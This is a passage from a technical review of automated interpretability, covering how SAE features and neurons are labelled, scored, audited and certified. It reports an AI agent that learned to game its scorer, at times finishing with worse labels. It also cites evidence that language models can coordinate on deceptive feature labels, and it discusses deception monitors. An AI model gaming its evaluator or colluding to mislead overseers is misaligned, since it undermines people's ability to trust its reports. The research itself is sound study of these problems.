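They then gave an agent tools to address each kind of failure. It could sample weak activations as well as strong ones, write near misses, steer the model, score its draft labels and save observations. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote and scored all the automatic labels. Human experts labelled the same features using Neuronpedia, where they could test prompts and steer the model. The table gives average scores for the 27 features that all three methods labelled.

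| Label by | Average | Embedding | Detection | Fuzzing | Features where it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 83.8% | 87.5% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 87.5% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 13 |
| Human experts | 67.6% | 85.9% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 1 |

(The study's own summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the automatic methods, but 58% is the experts' detection score, not their average.)

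The experts scored within two points of the others on embedding but did badly on detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to apply the label as a rule. They had tried to cover edge cases, effects on the output and the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones. The scorer handled these qualifications poorly. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. An expert found that another feature anticipates words related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Detection only tests which texts activate the feature, so correctly describing its effect on the output doesn't raise the score.

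Human labels did about as well as Llama 70B's in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, so the poor scores here are probably due to the kind of label these experts set out to write.

The agent could write labels of that kind too, but it had a scoring tool and gradually learned which labels scored well. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. It seldom used steering, which could not raise its scores. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times to gain two percentage points. In several runs it reached a correct label partway through and finished with a worse one. Even so, Parkhamchuk and Payne read the labels side by side and found the agent's typically shorter and more readable than Delphi's.

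### Is there a ceiling?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves limit the scores. If splitting or polysemanticity has left a feature with no pattern that a sentence can describe, a better method will not find one. They grouped the 27 features by token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its most common token. The table gives the average score for each group.

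| Token concentration | Features | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

They call this weak evidence for a ceiling, but two of their results count against one. The experts scored only 70.0% even on the most concentrated features, where the automatic labels scored about 90%, so poor features can't be the main reason for the experts' low scores. And a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi, so neither had reached the maximum.

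The studies that found large gains used measures, such as generative accuracy, that depend more on a label's precision than detection against random text does. On similar measures, the studies' results nearly agree. *SAGE* includes features from the same family of Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that Parkhamchuk and Payne used, and its closest layer to their layer 20 is layer 23. At layer 23, the agent doubled generative accuracy from 0.28 to 0.56 but raised predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.67.

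The baselines also differ. DAFI's 8% is for first drafts that had to pass tests on both input and output, while Delphi, which comes from the group that developed the fuzzing score, was tested only on measures that suit it. The agents also ran on different models, the small Haiku 4.5 in the SPAR study and GPT-5 in *SAGE*.

A fair test of the ceiling would use the features that seem hardest to label. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) tested agents on SAE features that are difficult to interpret, and the agents' labels had 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than labels from existing methods. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. The researchers argue that many supposedly uninterpretable features may only be hard to label in one shot. Their result is better evidence about hard features than the SPAR averages, but a gain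 of this size is compatible with many features having no pattern at all. In the SPAR study, the ceiling seems to have come at least as much from the scores as from the features.

### Sending only some features to an agent

An agent is most useful when an experiment could settle a question that the activating texts leave open. This happens when a label's boundary is uncertain, when a feature matters mainly for its effect on the output, or when several unrelated hypotheses fit the texts. A feature that responds to one common token rarely needs an experiment, and a label that is merely wordy needs only a rewrite. Of the 50 labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined, 16 (32%) had faults that an experiment might correct. Sending that share of a dictionary to their agent would cost at least $0.12 per feature, averaged over the whole dictionary, so a large dictionary would need a stricter filter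 or a cheaper agent.

Token concentration works as a first filter that takes little extra computation, because the pipeline already has the activations. It shows where one-shot labels tend to score badly, but not where an agent will do better. The SPAR agent scored two points below Delphi on the most diffuse features. A short experiment would be a better guide. The pipeline could write one-shot labels for the input and output of every feature, then have a cheap model write a few texts that fit the input label and a few that almost do. Running these texts through the subject model would test the input label, and steering the model once would test the output label. A difference in meaning between the two labels is not a reason to call an agent, since most of DAFI's features had such a difference.

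The agent would receive each feature that fails, with the texts on which it failed. A limit of about five rounds seems reasonable, because the gains in Liu and colleagues' study levelled off at that point and most of DAFI's runs ended sooner. The final test should use fresh texts and a score that the agent can't query, or the agent may learn to satisfy the filter, as the SPAR agent did with its scorer. If a feature still fails, the dictionary should list it as unexplained, because a plausible but wrong label would mislead anyone who searches for that concept.

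## Verifying labels by the million

Nobody will ever check most of the labels in a large dictionary against the texts they describe. The only evidence for an unchecked label is its score on an automatic test, and a score of 95% can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a feature is active in one snippet in 10,000. Using its label, a scorer recognises 95% of the active snippets and rejects 95% of the inactive ones, so the label scores 0.95 on a balanced test. In a million ordinary snippets, the feature is active in 100, and the scorer finds 95 of them. It also accepts 5% of the 999,900 inactive snippets, which makes 49,995 false alarms. Only about 0.2% of its positive predictions are right. If $p$ is the share of snippets in which the feature is active, $s$ the share of active snippets that the scorer recognises, and $f$ the share of inactive ones that it wrongly accepts, then

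$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The false-alarm rate $f$ would have to be about one in 10,000 for half of the predictions to be right. The usual tests are far too small to detect a rate that low. Even a scorer that accepts none of 100 inactive snippets could have a false-alarm rate of 3%. We would need about 30,000 inactive snippets without a false alarm to be confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. With Luna as the scorer, testing that many would raise the cost of checking 34 million labels from $31,000 to about $9 million.

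Whether low precision matters depends on what the label is for. An investigator who finds the feature active in a text and looks up its label can usually trust it, because it fits 95% of the active snippets. An investigator who searches for a label about deception and uses its feature to detect deceptive text needs the feature to be active whenever the label fits. The score doesn't show whether the 49,995 false alarms fit the label or are the scorer's mistakes. If they fit, the feature misses 99.8% of what the label describes, but if they are mistakes, the label may be fine.

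### High scores without good labels

A scorer can pass some tests without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* shows this with fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. Correctly marked snippets averaged 1.9 marked tokens, and wrongly marked ones averaged 3.6. A rule that only counts marked tokens, and is given the number in wrongly marked snippets, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. A version that doesn't use that number scored 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. On Gemma 2 2B, with only 27 test runs, this version's lead was too small to be conclusive.

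The language models do not seem to have used this shortcut, since their answers did not vary with the number of marks and removing the cue left the Llama scorer's accuracy unchanged. But a scorer trained on such data might well learn shortcuts. When a small model learned to predict activations in the stored snippets without labels, it reached 83% of the score it got with them.

The remedy is to report each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label and the score obtained when labels are shuffled between features. With snippets cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones, so the labels carried information even if their score is unimpressive.

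*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests the measures themselves, using texts annotated for whether they contain a concept. Its Missing Labels test removes some of the correct annotations, and its Extra Labels test adds false ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Besides top-and-random sampling, the measures that fail include recall on strongly activating texts and the AUROC. The AUROC's failure fits the base-rate example, since the AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of active to inactive texts. For the same error rates, it gives the same score to a feature active in half of all texts and a feature active in one text in 10,000.

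Another kind of control applies the whole pipeline to something that should have no meaningful features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. Its random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

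These labels may still be accurate. A random network turns different tokens into different vectors, so a feature can respond reliably to the word "stop" and be correctly labeled "stop". But the controls undermine the inference that a feature with an accurate label is part of what the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routine random baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is, because a random network should have few features for anything beyond words and word fragments. Checking whether features are stable across training runs may also help, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights.

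### Texts that fit the label but leave the feature inactive

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measures how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it, without using a label. GPT-4.1 mini is given 15 snippets that activate the feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

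GPT-4.1 mini's snippets might have failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations, so annotators rated 62 of the failed snippets, mixed with real examples and unrelated texts. They judged 79% of the failed snippets indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, close to the 83% for real examples. This means the features were failing to activate on texts that people would expect to activate them.

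The share of insensitive features in the whole dictionary may be higher than 6%, because the study excluded rare features and those that often became inactive when the surrounding text was cut short. These exclusions removed 79% of features at this width. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A better explainer can help only if the texts a feature catches differ in some describable way from those it misses. Existing labels seldom capture such differences. When the researchers added automatic labels to the prompt, the new snippets activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

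A label can also be accurate in one language and fail in another. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which can be written in either the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet, with an exact conversion between them. The test included both forms of Serbian. Karne selected Gemma 3 27B features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose Neuronpedia labels described meaning rather than grammar or spelling. If such a label is accurate, the feature should also respond to the Serbian translation.

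The features missed the Serbian sentences up to four times as often as they missed English paraphrases, and they missed Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as Latin script. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because a feature had to respond to the English original to be selected. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem. The wording of the labels gives no sign of these failures, so an auditor who relies on a feature to detect violent content could miss the same content in a less common language.

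*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends choosing test texts according to the kind of feature the label describes. A grammatical feature should respond to the same construction with different words, while a feature for a particular word need not respond to a synonym. By the same reasoning, testing a label about meaning requires translations and paraphrases, which a random sample of English web text won't supply.

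*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites evidence that labels based only on strong activations are not robust and are easy to manipulate, and tries to describe the whole range of activations instead. A high score doesn't rule out these problems if the test also favours strong activations. Puri and colleagues examined the top tenth of Choi and colleagues' neuron labels by simulation score. Their clarity and responsiveness were only marginally better than average, and their purity was worse, which means that more of the neurons' strong activations fell on texts that didn't fit the label.

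### Near misses

The false alarms in the base-rate example would probably be concentrated in certain kinds of text. For a label about the word "stop", nearly all of them would be texts that contain the word. A test can therefore find a broad label's mistakes with a few dozen hard negatives, where random sampling might need thousands of snippets. To estimate the label's precision from the result, we also need to know how common such near misses are in ordinary text.

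Ma and colleagues find hard negatives by searching for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, and use them to falsify labels that are too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) takes its hard negatives from texts that activate a feature with a similar direction, which tests whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B wrote labels for 100 random features from each of eight subject models, then scored each other's labels.

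| Explainer and scorer | Random inactive snippets | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen writes, Mistral scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral writes, Qwen scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over the eight subject models, so guessing would score 0.5. Taking the inactive snippets from neighbouring features removed about a third of the labels' apparent advantage over guessing. These hard negatives also removed a difference between Qwen's and Mistral's labels, since Qwen's had looked slightly better with random snippets, although the scorers differed too.

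Some neighbouring features may be impossible to tell apart. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat parts of Anthropic's work and had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They point out that SAE training doesn't limit how similar two features can be. An investigator may then have accurate labels for two features and still not know which one to use. Gao and colleagues expect overly broad labels to become a more serious problem as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

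Testing abstract labels requires a different kind of near miss. A feature that seems to track reasoning might respond only to words that often accompany it, such as "therefore". *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by inserting selected tokens into other text and having a language model search for counterexamples. If a few inserted words are enough to activate the feature, "reasoning" is a poor label for it.

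A program can measure precision directly for features that respond to fixed phrases. Gao and colleagues used short word patterns with wildcards to describe features. A computer can match such a pattern against an entire corpus with very little computation, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is easy to measure. Most concepts don't reduce to word patterns, and Gao and colleagues left an efficient way of estimating precision for ordinary English labels to future work.

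Puri and colleagues' four measures help identify why a label fails. One feature responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, so its label had low clarity and purity. Another label correctly named the feature's main concept but did poorly on purity alone, which suggested that the feature had other meanings too. A third was too broad and did poorly on responsiveness and purity. An explainer could rewrite the broad label, but it would have to list every meaning of the feature that had several.

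### Labels and effects

All of these tests concern the texts that activate a feature, so a label can pass them and still be wrong about what the feature does in the model. As early as 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that a label with a high simulation score can miss a neuron's causal role.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) estimates how often this happens for simple labels. It trains SAEs at four places in two small Pythia models and assigns each feature the next token that is most over-represented where the feature is active. It then takes the 150 features with the strongest associations at each place and removes them one at a time, on texts that played no part in the labelling. A label counts as supported if removing the feature harms the prediction of its token significantly more than it harms other predictions. To measure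 this, let $\Delta L_C$ be the increase in prediction error at positions associated with the label and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the increase elsewhere:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}} > 1.96, \qquad \Delta L_C > 0$$

Of 405 features that could be compared with a control, 45% passed, while 0.5% of equally active control features did. The pass rate ranged from 24% in an early layer of the smaller model to 58% in a later layer of the larger one. The association is clearly informative, but more than half of the labels had no causal support. Some of the unsupported labels may still be right, because removing one feature may have little effect if others carry the same information. The labels were single tokens chosen by a formula, so the 45% pass rate may not apply to labels written by a language model.

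Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a more general limit. Ordinary prompts show how a model behaves only for the combinations of activations they produce, so two models could behave identically on all of those and respond in opposite ways when someone changes a feature by hand. In their tests, predictions based on how a feature's activation varied with the output got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the method predicts no effect for features that are inactive at the last token.

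Predictions from gradients were right in 91% to 97% of cases. A gradient measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. One backward pass through the model per prompt computes the gradients for every feature in the dictionary, so this check remains practical for millions of features. It shows which features affect a given output and in which direction, but whether the label describes that effect must be judged separately.

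In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) need neither an explainer nor a body of text to label features that promote particular words. They look for features whose direction strongly favours a group of closely related tokens. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing such a feature changed the top token's logit more than removing a comparable feature without such a group. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met their criteria, so the method covers only the easiest part of the dictionary.

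### When the explainer and scorer share errors

Kim and colleagues describe automated labelling as a self-referential loop, because language models both write and grade the labels. Detection, fuzzing and simulation partly break this loop by comparing the scorer's answers with the subject model's real activations. If an explainer wrongly labels a feature "legal language", a scorer that makes the same mistake will expect the feature to activate on legal texts where it does not, and the score will fall.

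Shared errors can raise a score in other ways. If one model writes both the label and the test texts, its associations may affect both. For example, a model that associates deception with the phrase "trust me" might label a feature for that phrase "deception" and then write deceptive test sentences that nearly all contain the phrase, so the label would pass. The model that writes a label and the model that tests it might also understand a vague label in the same unusual way. The label would then score well but mislead a person who reads it.

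Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence still, because it involves no activations. Kim and colleagues' tool, DECODE, treats agreement among three explainers as a sign that a label is reliable. If each explainer made the same mistake 20% of the time, all three would make it together only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 20% of the time if they always coincided. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases can produce agreement, so they also use three scores and a human review. The review is the main safeguard, but the experts themselves covered only a small fraction of the dictionary.

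To measure whether a model favours its own labels, researchers could have two models write labels and score both sets. If $S_{ij}$ is the average score when model $i$ writes the labels and model $j$ scores them, then

$$\text{self-preference} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{11} + S_{22} - S_{12} - S_{21}\right)$$

This difference stays the same if one model writes better labels or scores more generously. Delisle and Tan published only the two cross-scored results, $S_{12}$ and $S_{21}$. When Paulo and colleagues compared scorers, Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Llama's labels almost the same fuzzing and detection scores, so any self-preference there was small.

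Another check is to paraphrase the labels, which should disrupt any private code between two models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, paraphrasing preserved most of the differences between features' detection scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82 for one subject model and 0.93 for the other. Fuzzing scores were far less stable, at 0.24 and 0.27, which is too low to suggest that they depend mainly on a label's meaning.

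More seriously, the models might mislead on purpose. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive feature labels. This matters most when a lab uses its newest model, or copies of it, to write and grade labels for that model's own features. A scorer from an unrelated model family would make coordination harder but would be less capable than the newest model.

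### Auditing a random sample

People cannot check millions of labels, but they can check a random sample. If a fraction $q$ of $n$ sampled labels are wrong, the 95% margin of error for the whole dictionary is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The margin is largest when $q$ is one half, and even then a sample of 9,604 labels reduces it to one percentage point. If about 10% of labels are wrong, a sample of about 3,500 gives the same margin. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, so an audit of a billion labels needs no larger a sample than an audit of a million. Checking 9,600 labels would cost about $16,000 at $1.70 each, the highest price Parkhamchuk and Payne paid for their agent. A person who spent 3.6 minutes on each label would need about 14 weeks of full-time work.

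Published audits are much smaller. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 38% of 50 labels inadequate, which has a margin of error of 13 points.

The checker's own mistakes may matter more than the sample size. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and the checker rejects 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. It will reject 13.5% of the sample, and a larger sample will only confirm that figure more precisely. Someone who knows both rates can correct for them, because

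$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

But learning those rates requires people to check some of the same labels. If they check 400 correct labels, the estimate of the 10% rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which grows to more than four points in the corrected error rate. An audit accurate to one point therefore needs thousands of careful human judgements, or a checker that is nearly as good as a person.

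An audit estimates how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't show whether a label outside the sample is correct. If 10% of the labels in a random sample of 9,600 are wrong, then about 1.2 million are wrong in a dictionary with 12 million live features, and the auditors have identified fewer than a thousand of them. That is enough to compare two pipelines or estimate how far to trust a label chosen at random, but investigators don't choose labels at random. If 1,000 of the 12 million features concern dangerous topics, the sample will contain fewer than one of them on average.

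The most important features can also be the worst labelled. Delisle and Tan examined the 100 features whose removal did the most damage to each subject model. In five of the eight models, Qwen's labels for these features had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.57, close to chance, while its labels for random features scored between 0.72 and 0.81. The labels were poor because a single direction dominated the models' activations, and the SAEs had split that direction arbitrarily among many features. When Delisle and Tan removed it before training, the low scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. An auditor should therefore sample important features and sensitive topics separately.

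Automatic scores for individual features are too noisy to replace such checks. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* finds that the ten features with the best detection scores on one random draw of texts overlap with the ten best on another about as often as chance would predict. For Pythia-160M, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores. By the standard formula for averaging repeated tests, raising that share to 75% would take about 14 draws per feature. Some benchmarks have similar problems. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the widely used suite SAEBench and concluded that two of its measures should not be used at their standard settings.

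### Certifying labels one at a time

Testing millions of labels separately can let many worthless ones pass by chance. If a test passes 5% of worthless labels, then 1.7 million out of 34 million worthless labels would pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that the usual label scores give no guarantee about what share of reported findings are false. It proposes controlling that share, called the false discovery rate, with knockoffs, which are artificial variables that imitate the real features but have no connection to the task.

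Anytime-valid tests offer the same control and let researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They work like a series of bets against the claim that the label is bad. Suppose a label counts as bad if a scorer using it classifies at most 80% of snippets correctly. We start with a value of 1, called an e-value, multiply it by 1.125 after each correct answer, and halve it after each mistake. If the label is bad, the e-value doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40. If the scorer is right 90% of the time, the e-value typically reaches 40 after about 100 snippets. If we only wanted to show that the same label is better than guessing, we could use larger bets and typically reach 40 after about ten.

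To certify $k$ out of $m$ labels while keeping the expected share of bad ones among them below $\alpha$, each certified label needs an e-value of at least

$$\frac{m}{\alpha k}$$

For half of 34 million labels to pass at $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 40. The threshold depends on the fraction of labels that pass, so certifying half of a larger dictionary takes no more evidence per label. If only a handful of labels are good, each needs overwhelming evidence to pass.

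So far, researchers have used these methods to test causal claims about features, but not to test labels. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tested 89 candidate features of GPT-2 on sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. Six passed at $\alpha = 0.05$, and published interpretations of five of them fit the task. Knockoffs selected none on the same data. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) applied related methods to intervention experiments. Bets that adapt to the variability of the results reduced the resources needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30.

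A certificate covers only the tested claim. A label certified as 80% accurate on balanced snippets can still have very low precision in ordinary text. If the snippets came from English web pages, the certificate doesn't extend to Serbian. False discovery control suits automated work in which a few wrong labels do little harm, such as choosing thousands of features for a statistical analysis, but it doesn't identify which certified labels are wrong.

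### Relying on one feature

If a lab wants to use a single feature to watch for deception, it needs evidence about that feature in particular. To be 95% confident that the feature misses fewer than 5% of relevant texts, the lab would need to see it respond to 59 out of 59 independent examples. The lab would have to repeat this test for every language or setting where it plans to use the monitor, so 20 languages would take about 1,200 examples. It would also need near misses, such as fiction about liars, and enough ordinary conversations to measure a very low false-alarm rate. If the lab intends to suppress deception by steering, it should also test the steering itself. All this testing is feasible for a few dozen features but not for a whole dictionary.

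A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If an auditor finds no feature with a label about deception, the model may have none, the dictionary may have missed it, or the explainer may have mislabeled it. The error rate from a label audit helps estimate the chance of mislabeling. If 10% of labels are wrong and the dictionary has three relevant features, the chance that all three are mislabeled is one in 1,000, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because an explainer that mislabels one subtle feature will probably mislabel similar ones. A better test is to give the subject model texts that contain deception and see which features activate, whatever their labels.

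## Labelling neurons directly, and labelling on demand

A lab can also spend less by labelling neurons, because a model has far fewer of them than its dictionaries have features. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, while the public dictionaries counted earlier have 49 million features for it. If every neuron needs one label for its positive activations and one for its negative ones, the lab needs 2.7 million labels. Writing and checking them with Luna would cost about $2,700, compared with about $49,000 for the features. At $0.39 per label, the lowest price Parkhamchuk and Payne paid, an agent could label all the neurons for about $1 million and all the features for about $19 million. Neurons also require no dictionary training, so they don't vary with its random seed.

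All this helps only if people can interpret neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still gives polysemanticity as the reason to look beyond them, but several other works from 2026 disagree.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features. In their main task, Llama 3.1 8B reads the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers", and should prefer "like" to "likes". The measure $m$ is the difference between the two words' logits. Each unit $v$ with activation $a_v$ gets an attribution score, which estimates its contribution to $m$:

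$$\text{attribution}(v) = a_v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

The researchers kept the units with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations. If the circuit is good, this preserves the logit difference, while setting the circuit's own units to their averages removes it.

Neurons had done badly in earlier tests of this kind, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. First, earlier researchers had used the MLP's output vector, which already mixes the neurons' contributions. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual attribution method was noisy, so Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which computes the gradient in one backward pass with the model's nonlinear steps held fixed. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results, which closed the gap with SAE features.

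They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons, which they interpreted with labels that Choi and colleagues had already published. They selected 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made it name the capitals of other states. On a set of 50 such questions, steering a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

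However, a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand because their labels made sense, and left out 234 others that also had high attribution scores. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 labelling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest claim for the interpretability of neurons. By its most generous measure, the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. In his October 2026 essay, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

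Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis in the essay's subtitle and says the figures come from preliminary audits. He also warns that they depend on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts this as one thing with offshoots, though a strict reader could count three. He attributes such cases to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

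In November, Tigges and colleagues published a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier units drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct functions. Most neurons had only one mode or had one that mattered far more than the rest.

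Agents ran experiments on the neurons to write descriptions of them, and other models tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was only with random text, so the earlier warning about base rates applies. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage, but the test covered only the neuron's strong activations. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

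| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Qwen3-32B, October 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had to make sense | The neuron's activations | Each pole, mainly its strong activations | The neuron's functions at strong activations |
| Who described it | GPT-4, in one attempt | Researchers with modern tools | Agents running experiments |
| Headline result | 1.7% interpretable | About 90% with one main job | 95% detection, 73% of damage undone |

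### What changed

Better explainers probably account for only part of the difference between 1.7% and 90%. In the comparisons described earlier, stronger explainers raised label scores modestly, and nothing in them suggests a fiftyfold increase.

The tools also contributed. Cammarata reports that the Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the software analyzed only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" would come next.

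The subject models also changed. GPT-2's neurons barely go below zero, but most newer models use gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two terms:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two weighted sums of the input, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A large positive $g$ opens the gate, and $u$ then determines the sign of the activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that at high activations, a neuron's positive and negative poles respond to nearly perpendicular input directions. It is therefore reasonable to label the poles separately, although this doubles the number of labels.

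Cammarata's best evidence that architecture matters comes from InceptionV1, an image network in which he and others had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. After he retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same, 99% to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for particular kinds, but they didn't mix unrelated things. This counts against the idea that networks become polysemantic when they run out of neurons. His work may also limit what we can infer from *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which finds that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, another old image network. But both results are about images.

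The definition of "one job" changed most. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, including a coherent set of activating inputs, a short description that fits, and a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. OpenAI's 2023 scores tested whether a short description predicted activations, while Tigges and colleagues put the causal role first and treat similarity between the activating texts as secondary. Researchers could separate the change in models from the change in definition by applying the 2026 audit to GPT-2 XL and the 2023 scoring to Qwen3-32B.

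### Reading what a neuron adds

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, published in November 2026, focus mainly on the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on prompts about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the token "John". Choi and colleagues' label, written from the neuron's activating texts, does not mention John.

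In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since the John neuron passes this test despite its unrelated inputs. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so one label could describe the output wherever later layers use it.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for detecting harmful text and for steering. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their labels, their strongest activating passages and a readout of their output vectors. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A lab that already has labelled examples of the harm it wants to detect would therefore still do better to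 train a classifier. For steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

A fixed, fairly small set of units also makes exhaustive experiments practical. The *Neuron Persona Library* steered each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons in both directions and prompted the model with "Who are you?" Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 were labelled as identifying the model as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled every reply, and no person has checked the labels, which describe each neuron's effect on only one prompt.

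### The case for dictionaries

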